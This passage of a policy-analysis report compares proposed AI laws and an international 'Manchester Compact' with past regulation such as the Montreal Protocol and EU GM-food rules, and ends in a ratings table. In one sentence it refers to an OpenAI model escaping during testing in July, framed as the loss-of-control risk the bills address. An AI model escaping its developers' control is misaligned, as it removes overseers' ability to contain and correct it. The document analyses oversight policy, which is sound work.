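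- Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This could stop a model that helps people make weapons, but approval at release comes too late for one that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did in July.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended. It fits the July incidents best, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

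The September surge probably made these proposals easier to put forward, but the main ideas are older. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed compulsory testing a year earlier. Congress therefore has proposals written for the problem at hand, which Romano thinks it lacked in 2002, but it does not yet have the votes to pass them. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress.

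Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of the House, had already proposed a bill to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes national safeguards for AI. The bill drew on anger that had built up over data centres well before September. Leicht calls it an ineffective version of a bad idea, and says its supporters now defend it mainly as a way to send a message. The bill would slow the growth of computing power, which could reduce some risks, but companies could keep training and running models in the data centres they already have. Local moratoria have the same weakness, and a developer can avoid them by building in the next county. The moratoria better address the local complaints that led residents to vote for them.

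On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always control AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. The September alarm and the letter from more than 70 MPs and peers plausibly contributed to Burnham's call.

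The compact covers subjects that fit the risk well, but principles without penalties are easy to ignore. Britain could ask the G20 to set a date for agreeing on binding rules, as governments did for ozone in Vienna. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so a slow negotiation could delay both the principles and the law.

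### The measures compared

The table rates the AI measures against catastrophic risk and every other measure against the danger it was meant to address. The ratings are judgements, and those for bills and proposals assume that governments adopt them unchanged.

| Measure | Did mass attention drive it? | Fit | Proportion | Enforceability | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US spray-can ban, 1978 | Yes | Partial: one use, one country | Good | Good | Good |
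| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Partly | Good once strengthened | Good | Good | Good |
| US nuclear safety rules after 1979 | Yes | Good | Disputed | Good | Mostly good |
| EU moratorium on GM crops, 1999 | Yes | Poor | Poor | Good | Five years |
| EU labels for GM food, 2003 | Yes | Good for choice, not safety | Mixed | Partial: some tests impossible | Good |
| US executive order and export controls | No | Partial | Uncertain | Order weak, controls strong | Weak |
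| White House accord with six companies | Plausibly | Uncertain | Low cost | Weak | Weak |
| FRONTIER Act | Plausibly | Partial | Probably good | Partial | Needs both parties |
| MONITOR Act | Plausibly | Good for misuse, weaker for escapes | Depends on the risk | Good with expert staff | Needs both parties |
| SAFE AI Act | Plausibly | Good | Depends on the risk | Good with expert staff | Needs both parties |
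| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Yes, over data centres | Poor | Poor | Good | Weak |
| Local data centre moratoria | Yes, over local harms | Very poor | Poor | Good | Varies |
| Manchester Compact | Plausibly | Good in outline | Probably good | Weak | Uncertain |

Mass attention helped produce both good and bad measures in the earlier cases, so it cannot explain their quality by itself. The two European rules on GM food, for example, came from the same public alarm, but only the labelling rule answered a specific complaint. The AI measures that officials can already enforce mostly restrict buildings or foreign access, while those that best fit a loss of control over AI are still drafts or principles.
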